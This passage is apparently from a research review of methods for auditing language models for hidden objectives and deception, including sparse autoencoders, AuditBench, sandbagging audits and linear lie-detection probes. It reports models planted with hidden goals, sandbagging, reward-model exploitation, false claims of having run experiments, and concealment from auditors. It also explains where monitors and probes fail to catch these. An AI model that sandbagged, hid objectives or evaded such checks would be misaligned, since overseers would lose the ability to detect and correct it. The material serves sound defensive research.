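Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues found that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fictitious study. The agents failed when the autoencoder's training data left out those documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. An auditor who found nothing with the second autoencoder, and concluded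 that there was nothing to find, would have cleared a model known to have a hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer agent and trained both an autoencoder and their own tool, which describes activations, only on general data. The autoencoder had entries for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model, and it did not reliably help the agents. With the researchers' own tool, agents could identify the underlying objective even without access to the model's training data, which earlier successes had depended on.

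The comparison is limited because the copy of the model that wrote the descriptions had also been trained on the fictitious study. A description mentioning Oxford might therefore have come from that copy's weights rather than the activation. Such a description would still suggest that the audited model knew about the study, but not where or when it used the knowledge. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, though they finalized the rules before grading all the runs.

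The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, whereas descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the objective behind them. Searching the training data, a simpler method, worked well when agents could search only the early data. They often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and reading activations gave no advantage in that setting.

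### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests auditing tools on a wider range of models. It has 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

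An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also has the model continue many raw texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
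| Also forces the openings of many answers | 51.6% |
| Also changes activations along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Another language model writes varied prompts for them, and without those prompts the same techniques did no better than conversation.

Tools that read or change activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the stricter training, these tools lowered success by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Pushing activations towards honesty was particularly harmful, because the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which sent the agent after false leads.

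Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with an autoencoder, and in 15 when it could write the opening words of many of the model's answers.

A dictionary can also contain the right evidence without leading to the right conclusion. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. The autoencoder showed entries for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, so a more complete dictionary might not have helped.

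No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, in which models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The autoencoder tool examined activations from 50 general prompts, and if none of them mentioned Anthropic, there may have been nothing to detect. When the agent instead had the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

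### Harmless models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an audit flags a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a blind test. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill during an evaluation. One team trained two models to sandbag and three to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, without performing worse. Another team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

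After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, but missed the other. They relied heavily on transcripts and prompting. Evidence from activations was hard to interpret and conflicted with other evidence.

In a second phase, the auditors were allowed to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer to a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task, but sometimes improved harmless models too. A developer could therefore use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. For capabilities that can be tested this way, removing sandbagging may be more realistic than claiming that it is absent.

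The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. The autoencoders showed some promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using them. They also declined to estimate general detection rates because they had only ten models across a practice round and the main test.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the method catches hidden objectives and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective, and the method raises an alarm on 5 percent of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect 100 to have a hidden objective, and we would expect the method to clear 855 of the other 900.

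If it catches 75 percent of hidden objectives, it also clears 25 models that have one. The chance that a cleared model has an objective is therefore 25/880, or about 2.8 percent. If the method catches only 20 percent, it clears 80 of them, and the chance is 80/935, or about 8.6 percent. In general,

chance after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the chance before the search, d is the share of hidden objectives caught, and f is the false-alarm rate.

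| Share caught | Chance after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 63% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

A method that detects 20 percent of hidden objectives is useful for finding them, because an alarm triples the chance that one is present and shows the auditor where to investigate. It is almost useless for ruling them out, because the absence of an alarm would bring the chance below 1 percent only if the method detected more than 91 percent of them.

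The hypotheses in earlier sections affect the detection rate, d. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a hidden objective is a direction at the layer examined, a 60 percent chance that the dictionary then has an entry for it, a 70 percent chance that the entry's label reveals the danger, and a 90 percent chance that the auditor notices. Each probability is fairly high, but the search fails if any step fails, so the detection rate is their product, about 30 percent. A clean result would then lower the chance of a hidden objective only to about 7.5 percent.

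AuditBench can't directly supply the detection rate d, because its agent always lists ten suspicions about a model and so never returns a clean result. Even with ten guesses, the agent's average success rate ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. If we treated those figures as detection rates and kept the 5 percent false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave a 5.4 percent chance of a hidden objective for the easiest type and an 8.3 percent chance for the hardest.

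A second method helps only if it catches objectives that the first one misses. Two independent methods that each catch 75 percent of hidden objectives would together miss about 6 percent, and a clean result from both would leave about a 0.8 percent chance that the model has one. But if both methods can detect only directions, they may miss the same objectives, in which case the second clean result would add almost no evidence.

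### How developers word their internal evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It reports that a Claude-based investigator used the tool that describes activations to look for differences between what the model represented internally and what it wrote. In one case, the model claimed that a new strategy for a browser game had won "in my runs", although it hadn't run anything. The descriptions of its activations at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment.

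This is a presence claim, and it doesn't require strong linearity or a complete dictionary. The transcript independently confirms that the model had no way to run code, but the claim that the model was aware of the invention depends on the tool being right about this passage.

The system card lists ten such patterns, including awareness of wrongdoing and concealment of an important caveat. Anthropic says it does "not find any of these to be indicators of significant misalignment concerns". That conclusion covers only the patterns the search found, so inferring that the model has no hidden objective would require several further assumptions. The investigator examined only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was unlikely to find an objective that had never led to suspicious behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, which later training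 could have changed.

The tool doesn't assume that features are directions, so using it to claim that a model has no hidden objective wouldn't require strong linearity. The claim would require the descriptions to include any objective present in the activations. In the models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, reconstructions from the descriptions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Nobody knows whether a hidden objective would appear in the part that the descriptions capture.

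The system card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, gives scores from 1 to 10 for how strongly a state appears in the descriptions and affects the model's behaviour. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). This wording is careful because a state can be present in the model without appearing in the readouts.

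A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the state to a particular choice. By this measure, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. This awareness also weakens the behavioural evidence, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. cheema complains that the card hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

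*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports both kinds of conclusion. Internal tools regularly detected representations of concealment and rule-breaking while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The assessment also found no coherent misaligned goals. Some successful readings are enough to support the first conclusion, but the second is informative only to the extent that the methods would have found such goals.

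Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a genuine absence claim under the heading "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The four grounds are experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. According to their headings, each ground makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined claim is stronger than any of the four, so it requires them to be at least partly independent, like the two search methods in the calculation. It doesn't require strong linearity, because it doesn't rely on a catalogue of features. The report also acknowledges that some misalignment limited to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

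In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, which were failures of behaviour.

### An experiment that could refute a search method

To make an absence claim testable, a developer could state in advance that a search method catches at least 75 percent of hidden objectives and raises false alarms on at most 5 percent of harmless models. Another team could then plant objectives in, say, 40 models, with ten of each kind:

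- **A direct objective**, which training examples state openly and which the model probably represents as a direction.
- **A triggered objective**, which affects behaviour only in a rare context, like the special treatment of Anthropic researchers.
- **A scattered objective**, consisting of many separate habits that serve one goal that no training example names.
- **A non-linear objective**, produced by training the model to pursue a goal while penalising any linear probe that can read it.

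The team would have to confirm that each model pursues its objective, using behavioural tests that the auditors never see. It should also use its full knowledge of the objective to check whether the last two kinds lack a linear description. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the team had failed to produce a non-linear objective.

Before they see any of the models, the auditors must settle their method, including the layers, prompts, time limit and rule for raising an alarm. Lee, Liu and colleagues judge that sparse autoencoders do not yet meet the standard of reproducibility, so the auditors should also choose one dictionary in advance or repeat the whole test with several. They must give a verdict on every model without knowing how many are harmless.

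If the method really caught 75 percent, it would miss 16 or more of the 40 models less than 3 percent of the time, so a result that bad would count strongly against the claim. Misses must also be counted separately for each kind of objective. Suppose the method misses one of ten in each of the first three kinds and nine of ten non-linear objectives. With 12 misses in total, it passes the overall test. But a method that caught 75 percent of non-linear objectives would miss nine or more of ten only about three times in 100,000. The result would refute the claim for that kind, and the auditor would know that a clean result doesn't rule out a non-linear objective.

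The auditors need to test the false-alarm rate separately. They would have to audit at least 59 harmless models, with no false alarms, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. Some of those models should have odd but harmless habits, as in the test by Taylor and colleagues.

If the method catches all four kinds, the auditor no longer has to assume that every objective is a direction. The measured detection rate would then directly support the claim that the model has no hidden objective, at least none like those in the test.

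### Planted objectives and ordinary training

Objectives that arise in ordinary training may not resemble planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because narrow extra training tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. They planted each behaviour with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can change a layer's output along at most 64 dimensions. This limit may favour methods that look for directions, and it would not apply to an objective that developed throughout training.

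Training a model on documents to plant an objective also gives it a written description of that objective. In AuditBench, models trained on documents confessed more readily than models trained on examples. When the document-trained models had received the milder training against confession, having them continue raw text revealed the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs. The objective in the audit by Marks and colleagues came with a fictitious study whose name a tool could find. A model that gradually learned to please its graders might have no comparable text to reveal.

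Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might plan it in its visible reasoning, where a monitor could notice it. But it might also resist the auditors' attempts to restore its performance, which models trained to follow a simple rule would not do. Because the errors could go in either direction, a detection rate measured on planted objectives doesn't give a safe lower or upper limit for natural ones.

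A detection rate measured on planted objectives can also mislead if natural objectives are a different mix of kinds. Suppose a method catches 90 percent of objectives that are directions but only 5 percent of the others, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. If every planted objective is a direction, the test gives a detection rate of 90 percent, and a clean result seems to lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. If only half of natural objectives are directions, the real detection rate is 47.5 percent, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.8 percent.

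Problems that arose by accident, such as the Russian answers from Claude Opus 4.6, could provide a more realistic test than planted ones. A developer could keep early versions of models with such faults and give them to auditors who don't know what went wrong. The sample would still be biased, because it would include only faults that someone had already noticed.

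## Linear probes for deception

An auditor may be able to monitor a model for deception without cataloguing everything the model represents. A deception probe is a linear probe that scores a model's answers, and a high score is supposed to mean that the model is deceiving someone. Its user assumes that one direction tracks deception, that it still does so in situations unlike the training examples, and that it isn't tracking something that merely accompanied deception in those examples.

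The last assumption is especially hard to check. The neuron in the translation example from Lee, Liu and colleagues could mean "doctor" or "male", because the two always occur together in its training data. Testing it on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would separate them. A deception probe needs similar tests, because its deceptive training examples may also be the ones in which the model plays a character or follows an odd instruction.

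### Apollo Research's probe

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported a deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B that many later studies build on. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example contains an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the start of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The statement's opening words are the same under both instructions and stop before it becomes true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on whatever the instruction changes in the activations, which its developers hoped would be an intention to deceive.

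The tests covered cases in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, or played a character with a reason to lie. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on insider trading and on the safety evaluation, and 0.964 on role-playing.

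An auditor also needs to know how many lies a probe catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. For role-playing, the probe reportedly caught 96 percent of lies with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual word fragments instead of whole answers. Once they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2 percent. Pooling fragments gives long answers more weight, which can distort the false alarm rate. For example, if 2 of 100 ordinary answers are very short and score high, they supply almost none of the fragments, so the threshold can fall below both scores and the probe then flags 2 percent of ordinary answers instead of the intended 1 percent.

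The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest answers, and later studies found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) repeated the design on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with 306 facts. A linear probe could fit any labels on so few examples (Cover's theorem), so the informative results come from other datasets. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on one of these but only 0.706 on Apollo's role-playing questions. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers use identical words and only the scenario beforehand differs, whereas in the role-playing questions the answers themselves differ. Model size may also explain part of the gap between 0.706 and Apollo's 0.964.

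Detecting deception from activations is also different from controlling it. When Bajwa and Poesio added their directions to the activations, the model changed its judgment of whether a transcript was deceptive, but its own answers hardly became more deceptive.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind ran a related test on harmful intent, meaning whether a user wants help with something harmful. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar data, because a probe with fewer inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. On new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the ordinary probes were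 nearly perfect and the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other comparisons were less one-sided. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined 113 datasets and found that improved ordinary methods did as well as sparse autoencoders where the autoencoders had first looked promising. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could detect if a question was answerable. On familiar data, linear probes were about 90 percent accurate and the best dictionary entries about 80 percent. On unfamiliar data, the results varied widely. A few entries matched the linear probe on one dataset, and both methods did badly on another.

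DeepMind's result supports the claim that harmful intent is linearly readable in the model and on the prompts tested. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, but that doesn't count against linearity, because an ordinary linear probe succeeded on the same task. The probe's success is only weak evidence about deception, however, because harmful intent is a property of the text a model reads, whereas deception depends on how the model's answer relates to its own beliefs.

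### One probe for ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. With the original instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.984, on lies the model had been explicitly told to tell, to 0.374, on a dataset where the model was pressured to misstate facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

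They then varied the training instructions, using 16 pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, as well as other wordings of the contrast between honesty and deception.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best specialised pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 on average |
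| Trained on part of the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The scores in the last row show that some direction separates honest from deceptive answers within almost every dataset, although it may rely on cues peculiar to that dataset. None of the single directions tested worked well on all ten datasets. "Deception is linearly readable" can therefore be true of nearly every dataset taken separately, even if no single direction detects deception in general. Lee, Canby and colleagues require linearity claims to specify a dataset, and here whether the claim holds depends on which dataset is specified.

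The average of 0.797 overstates performance because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's results. For a fairer test, they generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception and checked whether the matching probe did best. It beat the original probe in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in eight. If there were 16 candidates, chance alone would put it in the top three in about three cases. Knowing the kind of deception in advance evidently helps, but not reliably.

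Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception worry it and choose probes to match. This narrows the claim, which makes it easier to test but less helpful to an auditor who doesn't know how a model might deceive.

### When the label may be wrong

A low score can mean that a probe failed or that its test examples are mislabeled. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clear examples needed to tell which. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal, so we have to know something about a model's beliefs and goals to label its answer as deceptive in this sense.

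They compare the problem to a dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests it is acting out of habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be responding by reflex, without trying to mislead her.

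Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent with a reason to lie to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described the agent snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. A prompt may even change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, and they think its belief about its identity may really have changed.

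A low probe score on such answers may be correct. By the same reasoning, a probe that gives the lying agent a high score may have detected fiction rather than deception.

Simple labelling errors can also be common. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B supposedly lied about dangerous science. For 34 percent of the supposed lies, the second model disagreed with the answer the dataset listed as correct. If Llama was sincere in all of those cases, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

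Someone could use doubtful labels to excuse any failed probe. To prevent this, researchers should check the labels before they see the probe's scores. For example, they could change what the model knows about the listener's beliefs and see whether its false statement changes too. Correct labels don't guarantee that a probe can work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that deception might be tacit, like the knowledge in Smith's chess example, with no common internal cause for a probe to detect.

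### Lies with a visible belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to make their labels reliable by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief and reason about it openly. One model believes the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "allée", the feminine form of "gone". But if the user asks directly whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then says it has no information.

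Apollo's method did little better than guessing on these models. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 0.85 on lies told under instruction but 0.52 on the trained models. Guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies somewhat higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. An auditor would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to set a better threshold.

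The researchers' own probe reads the activation as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. It retained more accuracy than Apollo's method, falling from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why the probes did worse, the researchers also used instructions to give an ordinary model the belief about the user's gender. Apollo's method was near chance there too, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie however the model acquires the belief. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop in accuracy.

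These tests can only include lies that someone can already detect another way, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a kind of lie detection. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the examples.

### From deception to knowing falsehoods

The strongest results of 2026 come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on a narrower target, knowing falsehoods. These are statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had warned that this target still depends on the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced the problem by training mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, because a reader can label these from the text alone. Their dataset has 163,016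 conversations from 28 sources.

To catch misconduct that involves no false statement, researchers inserted a question after each of an agent's actions, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one set of sabotage tests, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, while the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. The probe also took far less compute to run.

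Another test used lies that no one could identify from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. A probe separated that model's lies from the other's honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, slightly above 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one that hid its ability in mathematics.

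A much simpler method did about as well on these eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The results are good evidence that the models' internal states carry information about these lies, but not that an auditor needs a probe to extract it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the mathematics model didn't believe it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the example also made the denial contradict something earlier in the conversation, which is what they had trained the probe to detect. So the improvement doesn't settle what the model believed without the example.

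Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers and 2 percent of the same denials to free users. An auditor using the probe while posing as a free user would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal when it talks to a free user.

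### Using a probe without a theory

A probe can be useful even if nobody knows what its direction represents. To the extent that police interrogation works, it does so because people tend to be more stressed when they lie, although someone can lie calmly. Cooney and colleagues use "the weak hope" for the similar expectation that an AI lie detector can contribute to an audit by detecting something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

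Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are sabotage, and a probe catches 73 percent of sabotage with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 73 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A slower and more expensive monitor then has to examine only the flagged actions, about 1 percent of the total, and could still stop most of the sabotage. This calculation does not depend on whether the model represents deception as a direction.

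A probe's usefulness for flagging sabotage depends on its error rates, which hold only for activity like that used to measure them. For example, a neuron that represents "male" identifies doctors perfectly only in a group where all the doctors, and nobody else, are male. A developer can partly address this by regularly checking a random sample of the actions the probe didn't flag, though the sample could also miss rare sabotage.

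Cooney and colleagues contrast this with the strong hope that a detector could support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95 percent". They consider this hope well out of reach for current methods. The statement claims that a belief is absent, and measured error rates support it only if they also apply to lies unlike any in the tests.

### Results that would count against linearity

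**Held-out kinds of deception.** Researchers could train a linear probe on every available kind of deception except one, test it on the missing kind, and repeat this for each kind. If the probe regularly failed on the missing kind, although a probe trained on that kind succeeded, this would be strong evidence against a single direction for deception. The results on Gemma come close to this pattern, but each of those probes was trained on only one pair of instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear probes on 28 sources, and these transferred well to sabotage by most large models, which favours a common direction for falsehoods told knowingly. This test matters most to auditors who want to rule out deception, because a new model may deceive in a way that no training example covers.

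A model can tell the truth while playing a character. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company, and answers truthfully when asked whether Boeing knew of software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not. Such examples make good controls because their labels are fairly clear, whereas it is less clear how to label a lie told in character.

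A probe that fails this control has the wrong direction, but another direction might pass. If no linear probe could separate truth from lies among new characters, even after training on both honest and lying ones, that would count against linearity. For an auditor, a failure mainly means false alarms, which take effort to investigate but can be identified that way.

A linear probe might fail on lies for the same reason that linear probes failed on black discs in Othello. Whether a model is lying depends on how its belief and its assertion combine, so a linear probe can detect lies in general only if the model has compared the two and stored the result. If the model stores only the belief and the assertion, a non-linear probe could make the comparison itself, and so might generalise better.

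Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe in sabotage tests. On most large models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On the open-weight model Kimi K3, linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks reading the same activations scored 0.94, and two more elaborate types scored 0.98. The gap between 0.89 and 0.94 is modest evidence against linearity in that model. The 0.98 scores are harder to interpret because the elaborate probes also read more of the conversation. A fair comparison would give a linear probe the same input.

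Given this result, an auditor who only wants to catch lies could switch to the better probe and measure its error rates. The result would matter more to an auditor who had already cleared a model because a linear probe found no deception.
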